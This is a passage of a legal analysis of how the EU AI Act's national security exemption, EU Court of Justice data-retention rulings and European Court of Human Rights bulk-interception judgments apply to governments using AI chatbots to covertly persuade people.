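The last paragraph of Article 2(3) narrows this reach. It excludes systems that nobody has sold or put into service in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The paragraph does not specify whose national security, so taken literally it would include the foreign government's own. A state that regards its exiles as a threat could then use such a system to manipulate people in the EU without breaking the Act.

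The better reading is probably that the paragraph protects only the member states' security. Article 2(3) opens with the member states' powers over national security, and Recital 24 rests on the treaty provision that leaves national security to each of them. That provision gives no reason to protect another country's security at the expense of people in the EU. On this reading, the paragraph would still be useful because it would let a Dutch service use analysis from an American ally's system without applying the Act to the ally. But neither Recital 24 nor the Commission's guidelines discuss the paragraph, so the question remains open until a court decides it.

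A European authority is unlikely to collect a fine from a foreign intelligence service, but it could do more about the AI's supplier. Some of the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI traced to China wrote for readers in Italy. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in the EU, so it has a provider's duties there whatever its customers use ChatGPT for. But when a state runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no supplier can see how it is used.

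### Building the chatbot

The Act also leaves room to develop persuasive AI before anyone uses it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) excludes systems built solely for scientific research. According to the Commission, developers may, for example, experiment with manipulative features, and scientists may study how people react to subliminal or deceptive AI. The exclusions are justified because nobody can measure how well AI persuades, or build defences against it, without trying it on people.

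The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A defence contractor could train a model on laboratory conversations with paid volunteers to find out which messages change minds, but the Act would apply if it then tried the model on unsuspecting users of a messaging app, unless the trial's purpose were exclusively national security, in which case Article 2(3) would exclude it. Together, the two exclusions can cover a security agency's persuasion system from development through use.

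It is less clear when development ends for an organisation that builds its own tools. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an early 2026 commentary from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that the Commission counts in-house development as putting a system into service, which the Act covers, even though Article 2(8) excludes development. The most natural solution is to apply the Act from the moment the organisation first uses the system for its real purpose. For a police force, the ban would then apply from the first message to a real member of the movement.

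### How the exemption got into the Act

The Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Governments added exclusions for national security and research later that year, in a compromise text that Slovenia drafted while it held the Council presidency. The Council and the European Parliament disagreed about the Act's scope, among other things, and reached a deal in December 2023, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

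Civil society groups objected early. In *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper endorsed by seven other groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned that governments could revive banned systems in the name of national security. It also argued that nobody can tell in advance which technology is exclusively for national security, because intelligence services and police use the same tools. Its example was Pegasus, spyware nominally for national security that police forces allegedly used too, with abuses in many countries.

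ECNL proposed that a government invoking the national security exemption should have to show that it was strictly necessary and proportionate, and that EU law should continue to apply to activities it already covered. It cited the Court of Justice's 2020 ruling that a national security purpose does not by itself free a state from EU law. The exemption in the final Act has no test of necessity or proportionality.

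Governments had a serious argument for the exemption. The EU treaties contain a provision on national security, and Recital 24 cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of security work and the national rules that already govern it. The Commission also notes that the ban on manipulation rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. That power is a much more natural basis for rules on which products companies may sell than for rules on what an intelligence service may do to a suspect.

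ECNL replied that the Act would not regulate security policy, only basic standards such as accuracy and robustness, which security agencies need as much as anyone. This is convincing for technical standards, since a security agency gains nothing from facial recognition that identifies the wrong person. It is less convincing for the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), which would forbid some operations. Applying the ban to intelligence services would have needed a different argument, for example that no security purpose justifies this kind of harm, or that a court should decide when one does.

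France led the push for wider exemptions, according to an investigation by the journalists' network Investigate Europe, which Biometric Update summarised in *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* (January 2025). The journalists analysed more than 100 documents, including some from the committee of ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions. France's backers included Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden. These governments reportedly wanted police and border agencies to be free to use facial recognition and to infer people's emotions. The summary does not mention any government asking for permission to manipulate people. The ban on manipulation does not cover national security uses because the exemption applies to the whole Act, and there may have been little or no debate about that result.

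Some critics overstated what governments had won. The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group, wrote that police with national security concerns could now use AI surveillance on protests. A week later the Commission published its guidelines, under which the Act covers policing and the exemption applies only to uses that are exclusively for national security. The guidelines don't bind governments, though, so a police force would have some room to argue otherwise. Experts quoted by Biometric Update disagree about how much the exemptions matter. The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker expects little effect in practice, while Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel objects that oversight mostly begins after a violation.

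### Who enforces the ban

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for the EU's own institutions. Market surveillance comes from product safety law, where inspectors remove dangerous toys or machines from sale. An authority can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. If a case affects several countries, the Commission can decide whether the practice falls under the ban, so that the same decision applies everywhere.

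Even within one country, several bodies can share responsibility for enforcing the bans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would have the central bank enforce them in financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission in employment, while the media regulator and the data protection authority would each enforce some of the rest. None of these bodies is an obvious place to complain about a fake activist run by the police.

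The rules on fines are also more lenient for public bodies. Companies risk the Act's highest penalties, but the Commission explains that each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, and how much. For EU institutions, the maximum is €1.5 million. In a country that has chosen not to fine public bodies, a regulator could still order the police to stop using the chatbot but could not fine them.

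Authorities have had the power to enforce the bans since August 2025, and by early 2026 none had announced a case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This is weak evidence about how well the ban works. The authorities were new, and some countries had appointed them late. A company may also have dropped a product because of the ban without telling anyone.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the ban on manipulation and the national security exemption unchanged, but it changed who enforces the ban against some of the most widely used chatbots. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI built into the largest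 online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines.

This gives one well-informed body the power to examine whether a leading company's chatbot manipulates people, but that power mostly covers only the company. If a police force uses the chatbot, a national authority remains responsible for overseeing how the police use it. When the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national authority must help the Office get it. A national authority that suspects the company can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

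The amendment also added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. Unlike the ban on manipulation, they do not require an authority to prove significant harm, since making such an image without consent is enough. The ban on child abuse material itself contains an exception for conduct that national law permits, such as police generating this material to investigate crimes.

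A ban on covert AI impersonation in politics could follow the same pattern, with no harm threshold and a narrow exception that national law would have to define. As it stands, Article 2(3) would still exclude anything done exclusively for national security from the Act, including the new bans.

### The code for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than Article 5 to describing political manipulation. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four main risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.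 A covert campaign aimed at voters fits this description well, even if each voter loses very little.

The code is voluntary. In the July amendment, the European Union stated that such codes do not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act, although developers can still rely on an approved code to show how they meet their duties. The code applies to companies that develop models and does not restrict governments.

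The AI Act may still affect what governments can buy. The exemption in Article 2(3) covers AI systems but does not mention models, so a developer that offers a model in the EU seems to keep its duties for that model even if an intelligence service is among its customers. If the developer finds that the model is dangerously good at manipulating people and adds safeguards, the service gets them too, unless it negotiates a special version or uses a downloadable model whose safeguards it can remove.

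## The EU Court of Justice: when a security purpose takes a measure outside EU law

The AI Act exempts national security, but several governments have argued that the EU treaties put national security beyond EU law even without this exemption. The Court of Justice has rejected that view where a state makes private companies do security work. It mostly leaves what intelligence services do themselves to national law and human rights treaties. An agency can run a covert persuasion campaign itself or by making private companies do it, so it has a good deal of control over whether EU law applies.

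### What Article 4(2) leaves to the states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect its members' essential functions, including safeguarding national security, and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The governments read this to mean that a measure whose purpose is national security is outside EU law, so the Court cannot review it. The wording gives them some support. The member states added the sentence about sole responsibility in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009. The EU already had to respect their security functions, so the new sentence may have been meant to do something more.

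The Court reads the article to mean that each state decides what its security interests are and how to protect them. But if a state's measures touch on something that an EU law regulates, the state must follow that law or use the exceptions the law allows. The Court interprets those exceptions strictly. In April 2020 it ruled against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had cited public order and security as reasons not to take in asylum seekers from Italy and Greece.

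### The two judgments of October 2020

Privacy International, a campaign group in London, had sued the British government over orders that made phone and internet companies give the intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The tribunal that hears complaints against those agencies asked the Court whether EU law applied to the orders. Britain had left the EU by the time of the ruling but was still in the transition period.

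La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged rules that made companies keep the same kind of data on every user for a year in case the police or intelligence services needed it. The Court joined this case with a similar one from Belgium and decided it on 6 October 2020, the same day as the British case.

In both judgments, the Court interpreted a 2002 EU directive that protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. According to the Court's press summary, *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020), several governments contended that Article 4(2) put their laws outside the directive. The Court disagreed, because the directive regulates what communications companies do with their customers' data, including storing it or forwarding it to an agency. The directive also lets states restrict confidentiality for national security, and that permission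 would be pointless if the directive never applied to such restrictions.

The Court held that EU law does not allow a state to make companies send everyone's data to its intelligence agencies, as Britain had done. It was more lenient about retention, where the data stays with the company until an agency asks for it. A government may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data while the country faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, but the government may extend it if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions bind the government, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the authorities are respecting the safeguards.

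Under the same conditions, a state may automatically analyse everyone's data. It may collect data on particular people in real time only if it has a valid reason to suspect them of involvement in terrorism, and a court or independent body must approve this first, or promptly afterwards in an emergency. For serious crime, the Court allowed only targeted retention, limited, for example, to certain places or categories of people. The Court thus rejected governments' argument that national security lay outside the directive, but accepted that national security can justify measures that fighting crime cannot.

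### What counts as national security

The Court defined national security as a state's overriding interest in protecting its essential functions and its society's basic interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state, such as terrorism. The general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, falls under public security.

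Vogiatzoglou has trouble separating national security from public security because EU law defines public security in very similar terms. According to the account in Verfassungsblog, they still differ largely in timing, since a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas threats to public security are general and permanent.

A plan to sabotage power stations would count as a threat to national security, unlike a rowdy protest, but election interference is harder to classify. A foreign operation to swing a national vote could plausibly destabilise a country's political structures, and an intelligence service might use that to justify secretly sending its own messages to voters.

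Governments can also use the fear of foreign influence against their critics. In 2023 Hungary created a Sovereignty Protection Office to identify organisations and people whose activities serve foreign interests and might influence voters. The European Commission sued. In the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026), Juliane Kokott concluded that the law creating the office infringed EU law. Advocates General advise the Court independently, and their opinions do not bind the judges.

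### What a state does for itself

The judgment in the French case also held that the 2002 directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself, without requiring communications companies to process data. The Court's conditions therefore apply when an agency orders a cable's owner to copy the traffic, but not when the agency taps the cable with its own equipment. In the second case, the state must still comply with its own constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

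This distinction makes sense as a limit on the EU's powers, because the EU has long regulated communications companies and has never run its members' intelligence services. It makes less sense as a way of protecting people, since the agency may learn the same things about them in both cases.

### How France kept its retention rules

The French government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to rule that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil refused, according to its *Connection data* (2021). But it also held that the French Constitution remains supreme in France, and that the Conseil had to ensure EU limits did not jeopardise the constitutional duty to fight terrorism and crime.

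The Conseil then applied the Court's conditions but left most of the system in place. It found that France faced a serious threat to national security, so companies could keep storing everyone's data as long as the government regularly reassessed the threat and administrative courts could check its assessment. Storing everyone's data to investigate crime was unlawful, except for less sensitive data such as names and IP addresses. The Conseil thought targeted retention was unworkable because nobody can predict who will commit a crime or where. It let criminal investigators use the data that companies were already storing for national security.

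The Conseil did order the government to change one safeguard. The commission that reviews intelligence requests could only advise the prime minister, and the government had six months to make the commission's review binding. No prime minister had ever ignored the commission's advice to refuse access to this data.

In EDRi's *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term*, campaigners accused the Conseil of disregarding European case law entirely. This is an exaggeration, since the Conseil used the Court's test and ordered the independent review that the Court required. The test proved easy to pass because a country with a lasting terrorist threat can renew a retention order each time it expires, and judges are reluctant to tell a government that the threat is over.

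### Data retention since 2022

In April 2022 the Court ruled out the French practice of letting police investigate crimes with data that companies had to keep on everyone for national security. It held that even very serious crime is not a threat to national security. The case was brought by Graham Dwyer, an Irish architect serving a life sentence for murder, who had been convicted partly on phone location data. In September the Court ruled against a German law, even though the law limited retention to ten weeks for traffic data and four for location data. Even a few weeks of such data can reveal a person's habits, movements and friends.

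In 2024 the Court relaxed one of its rules by allowing France to make internet companies keep everyone's IP addresses to catch people who shared pirated films and music. The companies had to store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could piece together a user's private life.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed in September 2026 to extend this approach to all traffic and location data. He would let a state order general retention for any purpose in the 2002 directive if the data stayed in watertight compartments and the retention was strictly necessary (CJEU, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). Belgium's 2022 law would fail his test because it does not require this separation and gives companies too much say over what they keep and for how long. *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (Berthélémy and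 Lund, 2026), by two digital rights campaigners, objects that the proposal would clear the way for new EU-wide retention rules. It adds that Belgium had already lost two retention laws after the Court's rulings, and that the "targeted" retention in its third covers almost the whole country.

If the Court follows Szpunar, states will have another route to general retention, so whether they face a serious threat to national security will matter less. Governments have kept passing retention laws since 2014, when the Court struck down the EU's own retention directive. The Czech Supreme Court found that the national rules had broken EU law in a long-standing and particularly serious way, and it ordered the state to apologise to the claimant (Šedová, 2026, *blanket retention of electronic communications data is contrary to EU law*).

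### Passenger data and self-learning systems

The ruling that bears most directly on AI concerned a 2016 EU directive that requires airlines to send booking data to national police units, which screen it for terrorists and serious criminals. The software checks passengers against police databases and "pre-determined" criteria, such as unusual combinations of route and payment. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the system, and the Court upheld the directive in June 2022 only by reading it narrowly. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states may process booking data for flights within the EU only if they face a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable.

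The Court also held that criteria are not pre-determined if a machine-learning system can change them without human intervention or review, a passage discussed in the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. It added that nobody may be able to work out why such a system picked out a particular passenger, who would then have no real way to challenge the result in court. Automated matching also produced many mistakes, and officers who reviewed the matches in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five out of six.

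The ban on self-learning systems rests partly on the word "pre-determined" in that directive, so it does not automatically apply to other uses of AI. The Court's concern about legal remedies is more general and applies well to persuasion. A chatbot that chooses its own arguments, or learns from each conversation which ones work, may tell a target things that no official planned or approved. A judge later deciding whether the operation was lawful might find no official able to explain why the chatbot said them.

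### Secret reasons

Governments often support a security claim with evidence that they refuse to disclose. In 2013 the Court ruled on the case of a man whom Britain had refused entry, and held that people must be told at least the essence of the grounds for such a decision. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes Hungarian cases in which the Court has since applied this rule to asylum seekers and to relatives of EU citizens. Hungarian immigration officials had to follow the security agencies' opinions without knowing the reasons for them. The government argued that this was fair because judges could read the secret file, but the Court replied in 2022 that a judge's access does not make up for a person's inability to defend themselves.

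The rule has had mixed results. After the 2022 judgment, Hungarian courts ordered the authorities to disclose their reasons. In several cases the agencies declared that the person was no longer a threat, without explaining why they had previously thought so. In others they gave a single sentence citing a criminal offence. In 2025 Hungary's Supreme Court introduced a system in which a prosecutor reads the file and gives the judge an opinion, but the person still learns nothing. Matevžič, whose organisation has litigated these cases for years, regards the *Bukla* case as the latest to reinforce the right to know.

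A right to know the reasons for decisions does not help someone whom a chatbot has quietly talked out of a protest, because they have received no decision. An immigrant who receives an expulsion order at least knows there is something to challenge.

### Does the AI Act contradict the case law?

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's security exemption conflicts with the Court's case law. Under the 2020 judgments, the security exception covers only what governments do without involving private companies, whereas the Act exempts security uses whoever carries them out, including contractors. The case law interprets the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which rank above the Act, so on this argument the case law should prevail. Governments had already sought a nearly identical exemption in 2021, in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy that the EU never adopted.

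The EU may, however, decide how far its own laws reach. No treaty obliged it to regulate AI, so it could presumably regulate some uses and leave out others. The directive the Court interpreted in 2020 treated national security as a reason for restricting its rules, while the AI Act expressly excludes security uses from its scope. Under the Court's reading of Article 4(2), national security is not automatically outside EU law, but that reading does not require every EU law to cover it.

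The one precedent for overturning an exemption is a 2011 judgment in which the Court struck down a clause in an equality directive that let insurers go on charging men and women different premiums, because the clause worked against the directive's purpose. A challenger could argue that exempting some of the most likely manipulators likewise works against the purpose of a ban on manipulation. But the insurance clause conflicted with the Charter's explicit guarantee of equality between men and women, and the Charter contains no explicit right against manipulation. The treaty's wording on national security also supports governments, so the exemption would probably survive.

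The case law still limits what governments gain from the AI Act's national security exemption. The Court would probably read the word "exclusively" in the exemption strictly, as it has read other security exceptions. Vogiatzoglou also points out that other EU laws continue to apply, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR excludes national security too, but that exclusion is subject to the Court's case law. A persuasion system that uses data that private companies collected can therefore be outside the AI Act and still have to comply with the GDPR.

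### Persuasion with and without private companies

The Court's reasoning applies best when a state orders a social media platform to promote its messages. In a similar case, Estonia required the telecoms operator Elisa to remove Huawei products from its network for security reasons. In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta concluded that EU law allowed this, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*, published before the Court had ruled. But she did not accept that the order was outside EU law. MediaLaws' *5G infrastructure, national security and EU constitutionalism* explains that she relied on the Court's recent *Protectus* judgment, which repeated that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable.

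By the same reasoning, a state's order to a platform would probably fall under EU law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users the main criteria they use to recommend content, and a secret order to favour the government's messages would conflict with that duty. The government would have to show that the order was proportionate. The platform would know about the order and could sue, as Elisa did, but it might comply quietly if it wanted the government's goodwill. An informal request would be harder to challenge than an order.

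When an agency buys profiles from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, the GDPR applies to the broker's sale whatever the agency plans to do with them. A data protection authority could therefore stop the sale or fine the broker. Either step would do little to weaken a mass campaign, since tailoring messages hardly made the chatbots in the 2025 experiments more persuasive. It might do more to hinder an agency looking for a few people with debts or a recent bereavement.

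The law is least clear when an agency rents a commercial model. The target's messages pass through the company's servers, but the company is acting under a contract, and the 2020 judgments concerned legal obligations. Vogiatzoglou's reading, under which any private involvement brings EU law in, would cover the contract, while a narrower reading would not. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, discussing spyware and data-mining tools that governments buy from private firms, call the reach of EU law "unclear and convoluted" in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*. A good argument for the wider reading is that the GDPR puts duties on companies that process data for their customers as well as on the customers. Even under that reading, states may restrict GDPR rights for national security if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, so the agency would have to justify the operation but might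 well succeed.

An agency avoids most of these questions if it downloads a model, runs it on its own servers and has its own staff gather information about the targets. It has not required any company to process data, so on the Court's reasoning the operation is a matter for national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. States that wanted everyone's phone records had to get them from the phone companies, whereas an agency that wants to persuade people needs little more than a capable model and some messaging accounts, which it can get without ordering anyone to provide them.

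## The European Court of Human Rights: the safeguards it requires for bulk interception

An intelligence agency that runs a persuasion system on its own servers may escape EU law, but the European Convention on Human Rights still binds it. The European Court of Human Rights has reviewed secret surveillance under the Convention since the 1970s. Its most detailed rules concern bulk interception, the collection of communications in large volumes to be searched afterwards, without first naming a suspect. Two judgments of 25 May 2021, against Britain and Sweden, set out what a state must do to use this power.

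### Why national security is no way out

Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, but a state may limit this right for several aims, including national security. In its guide *Surveillance measures*, the European Court of Human Rights describes a three-stage test. The Court first asks whether the state interfered with the right. If it did, the interference must have had a basis in law and been necessary in a democratic society to protect a legitimate interest. A government that taps phones to catch spies has a legitimate aim, but it must still prove that the tapping had a legal basis and was necessary.

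The legal basis for surveillance should let everyone find out who may order a phone tap, on what grounds and under what limits, although nobody can expect a warning before the police tap their phone. The Court gives governments a wide margin of appreciation, meaning considerable freedom to choose how they protect national security. It still reviews how they use that freedom, because a secret surveillance system can destroy democratic processes "under the cloak of defending them".

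A state can suspend Article 8 only by invoking Article 15, which applies in war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must notify the Council of Europe, and the Court can still review whether the emergency strictly required the measures.

### Complaints by people who cannot prove surveillance

People usually have to show that a measure affected them before they can sue over it, which is almost impossible when surveillance is secret. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers objected to a law that let the authorities open mail and listen to calls without always telling the people concerned afterwards. The Court let them complain without proof that they had been monitored, because otherwise a government could avoid review by keeping its surveillance secret. It found no violation. According to the Court's factsheet *Mass surveillance*, it accepted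 that the German legislature was justified in considering the interference necessary. A parliamentary board and an independent commission supervised the surveillance, although the Court said it would in principle prefer a judge.

In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), two people living in Uruguay, one of them a journalist, complained about bulk collection by Germany's foreign intelligence service, which was scanning international calls for catchwords. The Court dismissed the complaint after applying six minimum safeguards that it had developed in cases about ordinary phone tapping. National law had to state which offences could justify interception, whose communications the authorities could intercept and for how long. It also had to regulate how they examined and stored the material, how they shared it and when they destroyed it.

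Russia required mobile phone companies to install equipment that gave the security service, the FSB, direct access to calls. Roman Zakharov, who edited an aviation magazine, could not prove that the FSB had ever listened to his. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Court ruled in his favour and set out when people may complain of secret surveillance without proving that it happened to them. It first considers whether the law could affect the applicant, for example because it covers everyone who uses a certain service. It then considers whether domestic remedies are effective. If they are not, the Court regards widespread suspicion of surveillance as justified, and applicants need not show that they run any particular risk. If the remedies are effective, applicants must show that something about their own situation could make them a target.

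### The British and Swedish programmes

*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) arose from documents about American and British surveillance that Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, leaked in 2013. Campaign groups and journalists complained that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was running an operation called TEMPORA, which stored huge volumes of internet traffic. The government would neither confirm nor deny that TEMPORA existed, but the European Court of Human Rights used a parliamentary committee's description of two of GCHQ's systems.

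The first system tapped a very small share of the roughly 100,000 channels, or "bearers", that carry the world's internet traffic. It compared the traffic with a list of search terms, called selectors, such as a known target's email address, and discarded whatever did not match. The second system tapped even fewer bearers. It discarded the material least likely to be useful and ran complex searches on the rest. Analysts could open only what those searches had placed on an index.

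A government minister issued the warrants, which covered "external" communications, meaning those with at least one end outside the British Islands. That definition was broad enough to include the web browsing and social media use of people in Britain. The applicants also challenged the practices of asking American intelligence for intercepted material and collecting records from phone and internet companies of who had contacted whom.

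The Swedish case did not arise from a leak. Centrum för rättvisa, a Stockholm foundation that represents people in human rights cases, brought it because it feared that the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA) was intercepting its messages. Swedish law let the FRA search cross-border traffic for eight purposes, including external military threats, foreign espionage and serious threats to infrastructure. Each mission needed a permit, valid for up to six months, from a special Foreign Intelligence Court. The FRA could use selectors that pointed to a particular person only if this was of "exceptional importance". The foundation had not gone to court in Sweden because it thought no effective remedy existed there. Smaller panels of the Strasbourg court decided the British and Swedish cases in 2018, finding against Britain but unanimously clearing Sweden. The applicants then took both cases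 to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases.

### Four stages of intrusion

The Grand Chamber treated bulk interception as one process that intrudes further on people's privacy as it goes on. It described four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and initially keeps them, along with data on who contacted whom, when and from where.
2. It applies selectors to this material, mostly by computer. An email address used as a selector can single out one person.
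3. An analyst examines the selected communications for the first time.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, for example by writing a report or sending them to a foreign service.

Article 8 applies at every stage of bulk interception. The Court did not consider the initial interception a particularly significant intrusion where the agency immediately discards part of what it collects. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst reads someone's messages or studies information about a particular person.

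The Court concluded that a state needs "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess at each stage whether their actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, when the agency defines its object and scope. An independent authority must supervise the operation while it runs, and an independent body must review it afterwards.

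### The eight criteria

Two of the six older safeguards did not suit bulk interception, since an agency looking for unknown threats cannot list the offences or the categories of people in advance. For similar reasons, the Court did not require reasonable suspicion against anyone. It replaced the older list with eight matters that national law must clearly define:

1. The grounds on which the authorities may approve bulk interception.
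2. The circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications.
3. The procedure for granting approval.
4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using the material.
5. The precautions for passing it to others.
6. The limits on how long interception and storage may last, and the circumstances in which the agency must erase the material.
7. How an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about breaches.
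8. How an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what powers it has.

A country can be weak on one of these safeguards and still pass, because the Court makes a "global assessment" of the whole system, including how it works in practice and whether there is evidence of abuse. But the Court also set more specific requirements. The body that approves an operation must know its purpose and the routes the agency is likely to tap. It need not see every selector, since there may be thousands and some are strings of numbers, but it must know the categories. When a selector points to an identifiable person, the agency must record why using it is necessary and proportionate, and someone must check that justification separately before anyone uses the selector.

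Anyone who suspects interception must be able to complain to an independent body. The Court chose this over requiring states to notify people of surveillance afterwards, which it thought would achieve little when most targets live abroad. Where a state does not notify people, the independent body must give reasoned decisions that bind the agency. A state that sends intercepted material abroad must also make sure the recipient can store it securely and limit its further disclosure. These protections cover communications data as well as content.

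### What failed in each country

Britain's main failings came before an operation started. Warrants needed approval only from a minister, who is not independent of the government. Applications did not have to include the categories of selectors, so nobody could assess those categories at that stage. Analysts did have to justify each new selector in writing, partly by choosing text from a drop-down menu, and an independent commissioner inspected these records and praised their quality. But analysts did not need separate approval before searching for a particular person. The minister's certificates, which were supposed to limit what analysts could read, were also too general, allowing for instance any "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

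The Court accepted much of the rest of the system. It considered the permitted grounds for interception fairly wide, but did not find a violation on that basis alone. It found the limits on sharing and storage adequate, although it wanted the government to publish its shorter storage periods. The commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. The Court called the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, a robust remedy. The Tribunal could cancel warrants and award compensation, and people could complain without knowing whether their messages had been intercepted. But the Court held that good checks later on did not make up for the weak approval stage.

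In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights approved of Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court, which was independent, made binding decisions and usually heard from a representative who argued for the public's privacy interests. It accepted the Swedish court's lack of public hearings. A Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate had carried out 102 inspections over eight years and could order the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, to stop collecting intelligence or to destroy its records.

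The least serious of the three shortcomings the Court found was that Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. The Court was more concerned that the FRA did not have to consider anyone's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, or check how the recipient would protect it. The government replied that foreign partners had their own interest in keeping the material secret, but the Court did not think this was enough.

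The remaining problem was review after interception. Anyone could ask the Inspectorate to check whether the FRA had intercepted their messages unlawfully, but the Inspectorate also supervised the FRA and granted it access to the cables, so it might be judging its own work. It told complainants only that it had investigated. The Court cited the British tribunal as evidence that a state could offer a better remedy without endangering security.

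The British judgment also covered issues that the Swedish one did not. The Court found unanimously that Britain's system for obtaining communications data from companies was unlawful, and that its surveillance rules gave journalists' confidential material too little protection under Article 10, on freedom of expression. The Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), reports that the judges voted 12 to 5 that Britain's arrangements for requesting intercepts from foreign services did not violate Article 8.

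### Did the Court make mass surveillance normal?

All 17 judges found Britain's bulk interception system unlawful, and 15 found against Sweden. Several judges nevertheless thought the Court had conceded too much in principle. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak agreed with the result on bulk interception but objected that a "global assessment" allowed one safeguard to make up for the absence of another. They wanted minimum standards whose breach would automatically violate Article 8. They also wanted an agency to convince a judge, before it read a particular person's messages, that the person might be involved in activities against a specific national security interest, or in contact with people who were. They doubted that a colleague inside the agency could judge the request fairly.

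Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went further, complaining that the Court had decided the British case without knowing how many selectors or bearers GCHQ used. He wrote that the government's argument came down to "trust us". He also found its case against requiring suspicion circular, because the government argued that bulk interception could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and that it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion. In the Swedish case, he noted that the Court had not seen how the Foreign Intelligence Court interpreted the rule on selectors aimed at individuals. In *Judge warns of electronic 'Big Brother' across Europe*, The Independent reported his fears about where the judgment would lead the continent.

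Five judges formally dissented only on intercepts from foreign services. In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2021), Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues argued that the Court should have applied its end-to-end approach to that material too. Otherwise, a government could get material from an ally with fewer checks, even if it would need independent approval to collect the same material itself. The majority answered that states may not use requests to foreign services to get around their own duties, and that British law had enough safeguards against this.

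The legal scholar Marko Milanovic called the judgments a "grand normalization" of mass surveillance, as Lubin (2022) notes in *Big Brother Watch v. UK (Eur. Ct. H.R. Grand Chamber)*. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) considers this description more accurate than calling the judgments a win for privacy. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) adds that the Court no longer treats access to stored data as a separate interference needing its own justification. Campaigners who had brought the British case told Euronews (2021) that the Court had missed an opportunity to set clearer limits. The Swedish foundation Centrum för rättvisa was happier. In its *Sweden's mass surveillance violates right to privacy*, the foundation's head, Fredrik Bergman, said that surveillance was vital to people's safety but needed robust safeguards.

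The governments answered that they could not do without bulk interception. The Netherlands, which intervened in both cases, argued that intelligence services often do not know where a threat comes from, so they have nobody to target. Its examples included terrorism and foreign attempts to influence elections. It also argued that bulk interception can be less intrusive than an ordinary wiretap, since officials listen to nearly everything a wiretap collects but see only a small part of what they intercept in bulk. France thought independent review afterwards should be enough, without a judge's prior approval. Norway urged the Court not to set any fixed requirements.

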